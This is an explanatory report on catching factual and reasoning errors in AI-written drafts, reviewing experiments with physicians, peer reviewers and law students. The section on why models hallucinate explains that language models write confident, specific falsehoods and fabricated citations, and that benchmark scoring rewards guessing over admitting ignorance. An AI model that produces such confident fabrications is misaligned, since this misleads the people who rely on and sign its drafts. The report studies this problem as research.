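# Detecting factual and reasoning errors in long AI-generated documents

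## What a reviewer of an AI-written document has to catch

Error detection in AI-generated documents means finding what is false, unsupported or missing in a text written by a language model, an AI system that writes text in answer to instructions, before anyone acts on it. Doctors, lawyers, civil servants and researchers now use these models to write the first version of letters, briefs, reports and papers that go out under their own names. This report calls that first version the draft, and the person who must check it before it goes out the reviewer. Experiments with physicians and many court cases over invented citations show that even experts miss errors in drafts. Some of those errors could be found by reading the draft alone, while others would have taken an hour of library research.

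### How a false sentence gets written

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining, and it writes the same way, adding one likely word after another. Nothing in the training text is labeled true or false, as OpenAI explains in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). The model becomes good at things that follow a pattern, such as spelling, grammar, the layout of a legal citation and the tone of a hospital letter, but a fact like a particular pet's birthday follows no pattern. When the model lacks a fact, it still writes in the right form and fills in something that looks likely. The same process produces true and false sentences, so there is no reason to expect the false ones to read any worse. Content that a model presents as fact but that no source supports is usually called a hallucination.

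*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that post, makes the point mathematically. A model fresh from pretraining will generate errors at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate on the simpler task of sorting plausible statements into valid and invalid ones, and for arbitrary facts that sorting is close to guesswork. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say that it does not know, but most of the tests developers use to grade models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so a guess with one chance in 365 scores better on average than admitting ignorance. The guesses also tend to be specific ("September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn"), which can mislead a reviewer, because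 a specific answer from a person is usually a sign of knowledge.

The theorem concerns the model before that later training. A finished product that searches the web or has the patient's record will get many such facts right, but it can still garble what it retrieves.

### Seven kinds of error

Suppose a city official asks a model for a twelve-page report on lowering the speed limit on residential streets to 20 miles per hour. Every detail in the table is invented.

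| Error | How it might look in the report | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | "Residential streets saw 412 collisions last year." The police counted 241. | A source |
| Fabricated citation | A footnote to an article in a road-safety journal, complete with volume and page numbers. Nobody ever wrote the article. | A source |
| False quotation | The fire chief's letter to the council is real. The sentence in quotation marks is not in it. | A source |
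| Misrepresented source | A neighbouring city's study appears as proof that injuries fell. The study found lower speeds and no clear change in injuries. | A source |
| Faulty inference from true premises | Collisions fell 10% on streets with the new limit, "so the limit works". Two pages earlier is the figure, also correct, for streets without it: down 10%. | The page itself |
| Internal contradiction | The plan covers 48 streets on page 2. The budget on page 9 pays for signs on 84. | The page itself |
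| Omission | State law requires an engineering study before any limit below 25. The report has nothing about it. | Redoing the work |

The first six are errors of commission, where the text contains something false or unsound, and the last is an error of omission, where it leaves out something necessary.

A contradiction is the one error that a reader can establish without an outside source, because at least one of two conflicting sentences must be false, as *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) observes. Finding out which sentence is false, or whether both are, does take a source. A reader can also miss the conflict altogether. To catch it, the official has to remember the number 48 for seven pages. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, includes a checklist for AI-written documents that warns of numbers that are each plausible but do not agree,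 and of reasonable paragraphs that add up to a circular argument. Catching a faulty inference can also require expertise. Anyone can compare two figures of 10%, but judging whether a set of symptoms supports a diagnosis takes knowledge of medicine.

The four errors that need a source differ in how much of it the reviewer must read. A search will usually show whether an article exists, and searching its text will usually show whether it contains a quotation. A misrepresented source passes both tests. Damien Charlotin, who maintains a public database of court decisions on hallucinated material, distinguishes these errors as fabricated, falsely quoted and misrepresented. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) likewise separates plain cases of fake authorities and fake quotations from "trickier" misstatements of what a real case decided.

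Fabrication can also be partial. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) gives examples of otherwise valid references with the wrong journal, authors or identifying number. According to the UNC Law Library, the legal database Lexis plans a label for an invented case name attached to a real but unrelated citation. A hasty check can miss these errors because the citation leads to a real source.

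Some errors fit more than one row. *One note in three* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, has a category for plans recorded as done and possibilities recorded as definite. In the speed-limit report, an example would be "the council will adopt" where the minutes have "the council may consider". Even with the source open, the reviewer must judge how firm a claim it supports.

Omissions are especially hard for a reviewer to catch. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) examines the New York courts' model rule on AI, which requires anyone who files an AI-assisted document to "carefully review" it. He argues that reviewing the text cannot, even in principle, meet this duty for omissions. A lawyer can look up the citations in a draft, but nothing in the text points to a controlling decision it leaves out, so finding that decision requires doing the research the tool was meant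 to do. This slightly overstates the problem, because a reviewer who already knows the relevant law will notice the omission at once, and a list of required contents would help one who doesn't. But in both cases the help comes from outside the draft. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with false claims. Some clash with arithmetic or a well-indexed fact, but recognising others takes about as much expertise as producing the right answer.

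### Counting what a reviewer finds

Suppose the speed-limit report contains 100 checkable statements, and 5 of them are wrong. The official marks 8 statements as wrong and is right about 3 of them.

| | Marked as wrong | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Correct statements | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

Suppose an official reviews a report of 100 statements, 5 of them wrong, and marks 8 as errors, 3 of them correctly. The detection rate is the share of errors the reviewer finds, here 3 of 5, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct statements the reviewer marks as wrong, here 5 of 95, or about 5%. Precision is the share of the reviewer's marks that are justified, here 3 of 8, or 37.5%. Accuracy, the share of all statements sorted correctly, is a poor guide because a colleague who signed the report without reading it would score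 95%, higher than the official's 93%.

A reviewer's score depends on whether it is counted by statement or by document. The official caught 60% of the errors, but some researchers would record the review as a success because the official found something wrong with a faulty report. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of AI-written Arabic answers with the errors marked, labels stretches of text rather than whole answers because a single answer can contain both a wrong name and an invented source. Omissions have no natural place in the table because there is no statement to mark. Counting them requires deciding beforehand what the document should have contained.

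A low detection rate can mean that the reviewer could not tell the wrong statements from the right ones. It can also mean that the reviewer had a doubt and let it go. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose keeping these apart with the tools of signal detection theory, a method that grew out of work on radar. They call the ability to detect errors sensitivity, and the tendency to report one, given some evidence of it, response bias. The standard measures are

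d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a positive c means reluctance to object. The official has a d′ of 1.87 and a c of 0.68.

Now take a second reviewer, who finds 4 of the 5 errors and raises 14 false alarms. A detection rate of 80% sounds much better than 60%. But this reviewer's d′ is 1.89, practically the same, while c has dropped to 0.10. The second reviewer is no better at telling true from false and simply objects sooner. (Five errors are far too few to measure a real person in this way.)

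A study that reports detection rates without false alarms cannot show whether an intervention made people better at telling errors from correct statements or only more suspicious. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out a similar problem in evaluations of AI decision aids, which tend to report accuracy and agreement with the AI. Those measures don't show whether the aid has changed the threshold at which people act. More suspicion may still be desirable when missing an error can do serious harm. For example, ruling out a false alarm about a drug dose takes a few minutes with the patient's chart, while missing a wrong dose can injure the patient.

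### Planted and natural errors

The table is only possible because somebody knows about the 2 errors that the official missed. Researchers usually get that knowledge by planting errors in a document, then counting how many readers find. Because they know the total, they can calculate the detection rate. But because a person chose the errors, they may be cruder or subtler than those a model would write, and there may be more per page than a reviewer would meet at work. People may also read with unusual care when they know they are in an experiment.

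Natural errors, the ones a model made by itself, are more realistic than planted errors, but they come without a full count. If three careful readers find 7 errors between them in a real draft, then 7 is a minimum, and a detection rate based on it will probably be too high. *To Err Is Human* (2025) illustrates the difference, although it tests a program that looks for mistakes in published research papers. The researchers injected 90 mistakes to measure what share the program finds. For the mistakes already in the papers, they had people check each of the program's flags, which can show only what share of the flags were right.

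Court records document natural errors, but only ones that somebody has already caught. The UNC Law Library post calls it "somewhat chilling" that the visible cases are only those in which a lawyer or litigant got caught and the court reported it. These records show what kinds of errors reach a judge, but not how many errors lawyers remove before filing or how many nobody has found yet.

### Automation bias and verification cost

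Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving enough weight to evidence against it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes how the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to be aware of this bias. The official who overlooks the clash between 48 streets and 84 might have overlooked it in a colleague's report too, so attributing the miss to automation bias requires comparing how similar readers handle the same error with and without the AI's involvement.

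Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias may lead people to discount AI output too heavily, which would lose some of the benefit of using it. They add that because the purpose of human oversight is to reduce risk, overcorrection may still suit it better than undercorrection.

Checking a statement against its source takes time and effort. For scientific papers, Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, breaks the work into steps: identifying the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering the author's unstated assumptions, and checking that the evidence supports the claim. A skim is enough for some of this, but other parts require following the argument in detail. Each new reader who wants to be sure has to repeat the work. Ma argues that AI has made plausible documents easier to produce without making them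 correspondingly easier to check.

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the more time AI saves lawyers in drafting, the more they need to verify by hand, so the net gain is often negligible. The argument is based on lawyers' duties to the court, not on measurements. It is most persuasive when every statement has to be looked up, and less so for a letter whose facts the reviewer already knows.

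Williams lists four options for a lawyer when full checking is impractical: she can decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for parts she can verify, or verify what is practical and accept the risk on the rest. Many busy people presumably do the last. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) model how much assurance a partial check gives. They find that a passed check is worth less as the document grows and the checking budget does not, and that its value is especially fragile when errors are sparse.

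Suppose the official picks 10 of the 100 statements in the speed-limit report at random and checks them perfectly. The check will find no errors 58% of the time if 5 of the 100 statements are wrong, and 90% of the time if only 1 is. A clean result is therefore very weak evidence that the report has no errors rather than one, since a flawless report would pass only slightly more often.

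## Experiments with physicians reviewing AI drafts

Physicians in one experiment missed about two thirds of the errors in AI-written replies to patients, even though such replies are only a few paragraphs long, appear beside the patient's question, and usually cover medicine the doctor knows without looking anything up. In another experiment, physicians reached worse diagnoses after reading wrong advice from a language model. Some other studies are more reassuring, though most are very small.

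### Replies to patients

Nearly 90% of US health systems have a patient portal, a website or app where patients can message their care team. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that message volume more than doubled during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high. Some large health systems have therefore added a language model that drafts a reply, which the clinician can edit, send or ignore.

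Biro and colleagues tested this arrangement in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area and gave each 18 patient messages with AI drafts to review, edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained planted errors. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them, one had a typo in a medication's name and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

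In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, a physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only 5 caught the one involving ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply that contained an error.

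Depending on the draft, 7 to 9 of the 20 physicians (35–45%) sent the faulty reply unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least 4 physicians per draft must have edited the text but left the error in place. Sending drafts without reading them therefore can't explain all of the misses.

Biro's physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. These omissions were easier to catch than the previous section would suggest, probably because noticing them did not require research. Any primary care physician has learned the warning signs of a clot, and the patient's message described the symptoms.

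In a survey after the task, 95% of the same physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy and 75% safe to use, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced cognitive workload. Only 70% called them accurate, so at least 4 of the 20 physicians considered the drafts trustworthy but did not call them accurate. These ratings are understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts were fine and a physician who missed the errors in the others had no reason to complain.

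Biro and colleagues argue that complacency grows as a system becomes more reliable, so the good drafts may have made the physicians less careful. Their experiment could not test this, because every physician saw the same share of faulty drafts. If they are right, reviewers should miss a larger share of errors at work, where faulty drafts are presumably rarer than 4 in 18. But physicians may read more carefully when the patient is real.

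The sample is also small. If 5 of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be between about 11% and 47%.

A more serious limitation is that every physician received AI drafts, so it is unknown how many of the 20 would have recognized the ketoacidosis without one. If 18 would have, the draft did great harm, but if only 7 would have, most of the misses reflect how hard it is to diagnose a child from a short message. The same doubt applies to the vaccination guidance, since a physician whose knowledge is out of date would give the same advice without a draft. It hardly applies to the typo, which anyone could see in the text.

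### How far an edited reply departs from the draft

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) had physicians write replies with and without drafts from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital system that led the research, GPT-4 generated 100 scenarios about patients with cancer, each with a question from the patient. Six radiation oncologists first answered the questions by hand, then reviewed and edited GPT-4's replies without being told whether a person or a model had written them.

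The oncologists judged 82.1% of GPT-4's replies safe, and 58.3% acceptable to send unedited. They thought 7.1% could put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and 0.6% could pose a risk of death. The risk usually came from missing advice to seek care urgently, as in the blood-clot draft in Biro's experiment. The ratings cover an old model and invented cases, so they are a poor guide to how often a current product is wrong.

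The findings on how the oncologists used the drafts have held up better. Their edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies physicians had written by hand. They often kept GPT-4's explanations of the illness or treatment, perhaps because they found them useful. But GPT-4 also gave less direct instruction than the physicians did, so a reply that stays close to its draft may fail to tell the patient to go to the hospital. Similarity in content doesn't measure how many errors remain, however, because an oncologist can keep four paragraphs of education and still add the one urgent instruction that was missing.

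The oncologists were not told who wrote the drafts, so trust in AI does not easily explain why they stayed close to the text. In 31% of cases, they thought a human had written a GPT-4 reply. People may stay close to any draft they are given to edit.

In real inboxes, clinicians have mostly not used the drafts. Hu and colleagues' review includes a health system where staff used 12% of about 21,000 drafts and another where average use was 20%. At a third, usage rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Clinicians who discard most drafts also discard many of the errors in them. The 35% to 45% in Biro's simulation therefore does not estimate how often doctors send an untouched draft at work.

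That protection may weaken as the drafts improve. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) had six clinicians rate three replies to each of 51 patient messages without knowing the source of each reply. One reply came from the drafting tool of Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, and the other two came from systems that the researchers' institution had built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 on a five-point quality scale, against 4.27 and 4.39 for the newer systems. The clinicians also expected the newer systems' drafts to need much less editing.

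Cao and colleagues did not measure editing time or patient outcomes, and they say they did not establish clinical safety. Better drafts should contain fewer errors, but if physicians use more of the drafts and edit them less, a larger share of the remaining errors could reach patients.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

In the message studies, the model wrote the text that the patient would receive. A physician can also read a model's advice and then write an independent answer, which gives the physician more opportunity to reject an error.

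Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial between June and August 2025 and published it first as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and then in *NEJM AI*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients from short written descriptions. They could use conventional resources and, if they chose, ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case. Half of the physicians got the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

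According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each, their top diagnosis and the next steps they proposed. Three physicians scored the responses without knowing which group each participant was in.

The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Top-diagnosis accuracy was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

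The effect of a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points, because the averages include the three cases in which both groups had unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the raw gap of 11.6 points overall was about 23 points on the three flawed cases. Also, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians in the second group never read the errors.

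Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. If they are right, the physicians might have done just as badly after reading a wrong note from a colleague, and the trial measured the effect of misinformation rather than of trust in AI.

The trial cannot decide between these readings, because both groups received their advice from ChatGPT. The missing control is a group that reads the same wrong recommendations, word for word, under the name of a human colleague. A full version would have four groups, with sound or flawed advice under either an AI label or a human one. Automation bias would then be the extra harm that an error does when it carries the AI label:

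extra harm = (AI, sound − AI, flawed) − (human, sound − human, flawed)

Each term is a group's average score. Suppose flawed advice lowers scores by 14 points when it is labeled as AI advice. If it also lowers them by 14 points when it carries the colleague's name, the extra harm is zero and Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right. If it lowers them by only 4 points under the colleague's name, 10 of the 14 points are due to the AI label. Such a trial would have to be much larger than the original, because with four groups of 22, the uncertainty would be roughly 8 points in either direction, too large to detect a modest bias.

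Adding a group that receives no advice would also show whether flawed advice leaves physicians worse off than they would be alone, a question that matters at least as much to a hospital. The dispute over the cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Warnings about AI could reduce undue trust in a machine, but they would do little if wrong suggestions have the same effect whatever their source. In that case, it might help more to have physicians write down their own diagnosis before they see the advice.

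Breast screening, where two readers examine each mammogram, offers some evidence on whether the source of an error affects how often reviewers correct it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of a correct final decision when the wrong first opinion came from AI rather than from a human. Automation bias predicts the opposite, and radiologists in an experiment recounted in *Augmentation or erosion?* often followed wrong mammogram categories that they believed came from an AI product. The screening result does not settle the dispute, because the AI and the human first readers made different mistakes, and the AI's may have been easier to spot. Final accuracy was also lower when the AI read first, at 80.8% against 85.0% when a human did.

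### When most of the advice is good

Qazi and colleagues made half of the advice given to one group wrong. This helps measure the effect of an error but shows little about whether physicians benefit from a tool that is usually right.

An earlier trial, from 2024, included a group without AI and used no planted errors. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarizes it, 50 physicians worked through up to six vignettes in an hour, some with access to a language model and some with conventional resources alone. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access to the model therefore gained almost nothing from it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors simply copy what a model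 writes. Qazi's participants had ready-made recommendations and hours of AI training, and either could have made them more willing to follow the advice.

Radiologists who used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to interpret brain MRI reports benefited much more. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* compares their diagnoses with and without the model in 500 cases. The errors in the advice were ones the model had made itself, rather than ones planted for the experiment.

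| Radiologist alone | With the model | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 362 |
| Wrong | Right | 104 |
| Right | Wrong | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

The radiologists were right in 386 cases (77%) without the model and 466 (93%) with it. In the 24 cases in the third row, a radiologist who had the right diagnosis alone ended up with a wrong one with the model. A study that planted errors in half of the cases would have produced many more of these losses and fewer gains. A hospital would need to know both the rise in accuracy and the number of losses to judge a tool.

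*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which used ChatGPT-5.1. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each diagnosed six vignettes with the model's recommendations available. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, and unlike in the first trial, every physician received them. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light color. Three language models from different families produced the ratings.

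The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This suggests that physicians can still correct their decisions when something points them to a doubtful recommendation. It does not show that they became better at finding errors themselves, since the ratings helped identify them. The average could also have risen because a green rating made physicians more willing to follow good advice. Physicians received the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so their separate effects cannot be determined from this trial.

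Using a newer model to write the drafts mainly changes how often physicians encounter errors the model made itself. It does not make planted errors easier to catch, because the researchers choose those errors.

### Reports, discharge notes and summaries

Radiologists, emergency doctors and hospital physicians also sign longer documents. Errors in AI-generated versions of these documents are common enough to matter. Fox and colleagues audited notes from three commercial tools and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them.

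In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot with 20 chest CT scans and three readers, one board-certified radiologist and two residents. Each reader reported every scan, half of them from a simulated AI draft and half from a standard template. To make the drafts, the researchers had GPT-4 insert the findings of the original report into a template. In half of the cases, GPT-4 also introduced one to three errors, such as inventing a finding or omitting a real one. An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors.

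Reports that began as AI drafts averaged 0.27 such errors, compared with 0.38 for those that began as templates, but the difference was not statistically significant. The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with templates to 435 with AI drafts. Acosta and colleagues conclude that drafts may save time without compromising accuracy, even when some contain errors.

The pilot has the control group that Biro's experiment lacked, but it is far too small to establish that drafts are safe. The averages imply about 8 errors in the 30 reports written with AI drafts and 11 in the 29 written with templates. A rough calculation that treats the reports as independent puts the true error rate with AI drafts anywhere from about 70% lower to 75% higher than with templates. Only about half of the 30 AI drafts had planted errors, so there is even less evidence on how readers handle faulty drafts.

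Adding more scans would not fully solve this, because readers differ. Suppose 3 in 10 radiologists tend to accept whatever a draft contains. A random group of three would include none of them about a third of the time, and the drafts would then look safe however many scans each reader examined. Even these three readers varied in speed. With the drafts, two were faster on average and the third was slightly slower, though all three had lower median times.

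The conditions may also have made review easier than it would be in a hospital. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether right or wrong, so readers could see where to look for false positives. The comparison reports started from a template of ready-made sentences stating that everything is normal, so a reader who overlooked a tumor left a false sentence there too. Four of the seven authors were part-time employees of a company that makes radiology AI.

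*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes. The auditors found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians had each worked from the draft with the invented treatment, and all but the least experienced removed it. This result is much better than that of Biro's experiment, but it concerns a single error that contradicted what happened to the patient.

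The auditors also checked whether the physicians left out the same six items when they wrote the notes by hand, and found that they did in 21 of 36 notes (58%). The researchers infer that most of these items were not critical to safety. Counting omissions in the AI drafts alone would have treated these gaps as model errors, even though the physicians left them more often than not.

The most recent study had reviewers search for naturally occurring errors in AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a system that flags possible errors and tested it partly by measuring how three clinicians did without the flags. The clinicians saw the source text and the summary side by side, highlighted important source sentences that the summary left out, and then edited the summary. Over 38 unaided reviews, they found 50.4% of the omissions on average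 and removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that contained hallucinations.

These clinicians had co-authored the paper, knew they were looking for errors, had the source in front of them and spent over 11 minutes on each review. Even so, they missed half of the omissions on average. Individual rates varied widely, at 70%, 63% and 20%.

Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement about what counts as an omission. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to decide which missing sentences were important. The clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and only 15% of those were omissions by that standard. Many of the rest may be sentences that a clinician would reasonably want in a summary. Two clinicians who independently labeled a sample of documents also disagreed at times. Their agreement was 0.85 for hospital stays and 0.72 for consultations, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

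### Finding, correcting and diagnosing

The studies differ most in what they count as success.

| Study | What the physicians did | What the researchers measured | Comparison without an AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Edited and sent replies | Whether the planted error was gone | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Wrote replies, then edited drafts | Ratings of the drafts, and how close the edited replies stayed to them | Replies by the same physicians |
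| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 | Diagnosed cases with optional advice | Quality of the diagnosis and reasoning | None |
| Acosta and colleagues | Edited and signed reports | All significant errors in the signed report | Reports from a standard template |
| Bedi and colleagues | Highlighted omissions and edited summaries | Omissions found, and hallucinated sentences changed | None |

Clinicians who find an error may not correct it. Bedi's clinicians highlighted about half of the omissions, but by an automated count their editing lowered the omission rate by only about 12 percentage points. Biro's two-thirds figure is a rate of uncorrected errors, which includes any typo that a physician noticed but judged harmless. The share of errors that physicians failed to notice could therefore be lower.

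A physician can also correct an error without getting the case right. Deleting the false sentence about a stomach virus from the reply about the child with ketoacidosis would not make the child safer unless the physician also added an instruction to go to the emergency department.

A correct diagnosis also doesn't necessarily mean that the participant found the error. About 30% of the participants in Qazi's first trial did not consult ChatGPT, and some of them presumably reached the right answer without seeing the wrong advice. Others may have read the advice, partly believed it and still named the correct disease first. The trial's score is a good measure of how much the advice affected clinical reasoning, but we cannot convert it into a detection rate.

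The most useful measure for deciding whether doctors should sign AI drafts is the number of serious errors in the signed text, compared with the number in texts the same doctors write without AI. Acosta's pilot comes closest to that design. Repeating it with several dozen readers and real AI drafts would be far more informative than another small study of planted errors with no control group.

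## Experiments and surveys with lawyers, peer reviewers and lay readers

Reviewers missed most planted errors in long documents well before language models could write them. In two trials at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, peer reviewers (researchers who assess a paper before a journal publishes it) found between a quarter and a third of the major errors in papers written by people. The physicians in Biro's experiment caught about a third of the faulty AI drafts, so missing two thirds does not by itself show that people trust machines too much. Experiments with law students and lay readers come closer to isolating the effect of AI.

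### Peer reviewers and planted errors

In a trial presented in 1997, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues put eight errors into a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 responded. The median reviewer spotted two errors, nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none, according to Smith (1997), in *Peer review*.

The researchers also varied the conditions of review. Some reviewers did not know who had written the paper, and some had to sign their reports. Neither condition made a significant difference, and average scores ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1 errors. One group believed it was doing an ordinary review for the journal. Godlee combined its results with those of a similar group that knew about the study. Their joint average of 1.9 was close to the other groups' averages, so there is no sign that knowing about the test made a large difference.

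Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analyzed a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. The researchers sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third (29% to 33%). They did particularly badly on errors about the context of the study, presumably because recognizing those takes knowledge of earlier research. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, so these averages are far more precise than any from the physician experiments.

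Lack of time does not seem to explain why the reviewers missed errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that they spent just under two hours on a paper, with or without training.

Training slightly improved peer reviewers' detection of errors, but only temporarily. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), some reviewers attended a workshop and others received a self-teaching package. The two trained groups then identified an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 in the untrained group, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. The trained reviewers had also become more likely to recommend rejection, at 92% and 84% compared with 76%. These figures do not include false alarms, so the trained reviewers may have become better at recognizing errors or just more ready to object.

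The counts are low partly because a peer reviewer's job is to judge whether a paper should be published, and a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. Even without training, 76% of reviewers recommended rejection, a reasonable verdict on a paper with nine major errors, although they had named only about two of them. Reviewers most often found biased randomization, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper had identified it, compared with less than 40% of those who did not.

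A doctor or lawyer who signs a document has to keep checking after finding the first error, because any others will go out under the same signature. The *BMJ* figures may therefore understate how many errors people can find when they have to find them all. Even so, the figures make it less surprising that fabricated references have passed peer review.

### Law students with and without AI

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which the same people worked both with and without AI, a comparison that most of the physician studies lack. In the trial, 127 law students at the universities of Michigan and Minnesota completed six assignments, such as writing an email to a client, drafting a contract and analyzing a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), each student did two assignments without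 AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. o1-preview is an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI is a legal research product that retrieves legal sources and bases its text on them.

LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025) reports that students' finished work contained 11 hallucinations when they had used o1-preview and 3 when they had used Vincent AI. An earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students who worked without AI produced roughly as many hallucinations as those who used Vincent AI.

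If every student finished every assignment, each condition produced 254 pieces of work. The 11 surviving hallucinations with o1-preview then amount to one per 23 assignments, and the 3 with Vincent to one per 85. With counts this small, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time even if hallucinations were equally likely to survive with either tool. This rough calculation treats each hallucination as independent.

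The counts also don't give a detection rate, because they cover only the invented material left in the work students handed in. Perhaps o1-preview produced much more of it than Vincent did, and the students removed most of it. Or the two tools may have produced similar amounts, but students could remove Vincent's errors more easily because they had a source to check against. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing each tool's raw output with the submitted work.

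Despite the hallucinations, work done with o1-preview was better overall. Its quality was about 10% to 28% higher on four of the six assignments, while Vincent's gains were 8% to 15%. Much of the improvement was in clarity, organization and professionalism. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, except on one assignment, where o1-preview improved it. In that assignment, students analyzed a single complaint that the researchers had given them, so they already had the only source they needed to check.

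Supervising lawyers often judge a junior's memo partly by how well it is written, because careless writing tends to go with careless research. If AI improves the writing without reliably improving the accuracy, good writing becomes a weaker sign that the research is sound.

Both tools also saved time on five of the six assignments, by 12% to 28% for o1-preview and 14% to 37% for Vincent. Students may have saved some of that time by skipping checks, which a firm would still have to spend time on.

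OpenAI and vLex, which owns Vincent, gave the students free access but did not fund the trial. Both tools date from 2024, so the counts are a poor guide to how much false material current products generate.

A reviewer also needs to understand the law well enough to notice when a draft misstates it, and students who let a model do their early research might never learn it. In a newer trial with about 100 law students, though, using AI in the initial stages did not reduce their later comprehension of the legal principles, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Schwarcz, a co-author of the study, credits AI with giving participants a stronger understanding of the governing law.

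Students in an experiment have no client or judge waiting for their work. Practicing lawyers know more law and have more to lose from a mistake, but they may have less time for each document. Court records, covered in the next section, show some of the errors they have missed.

### Lay readers who know the model is usually right

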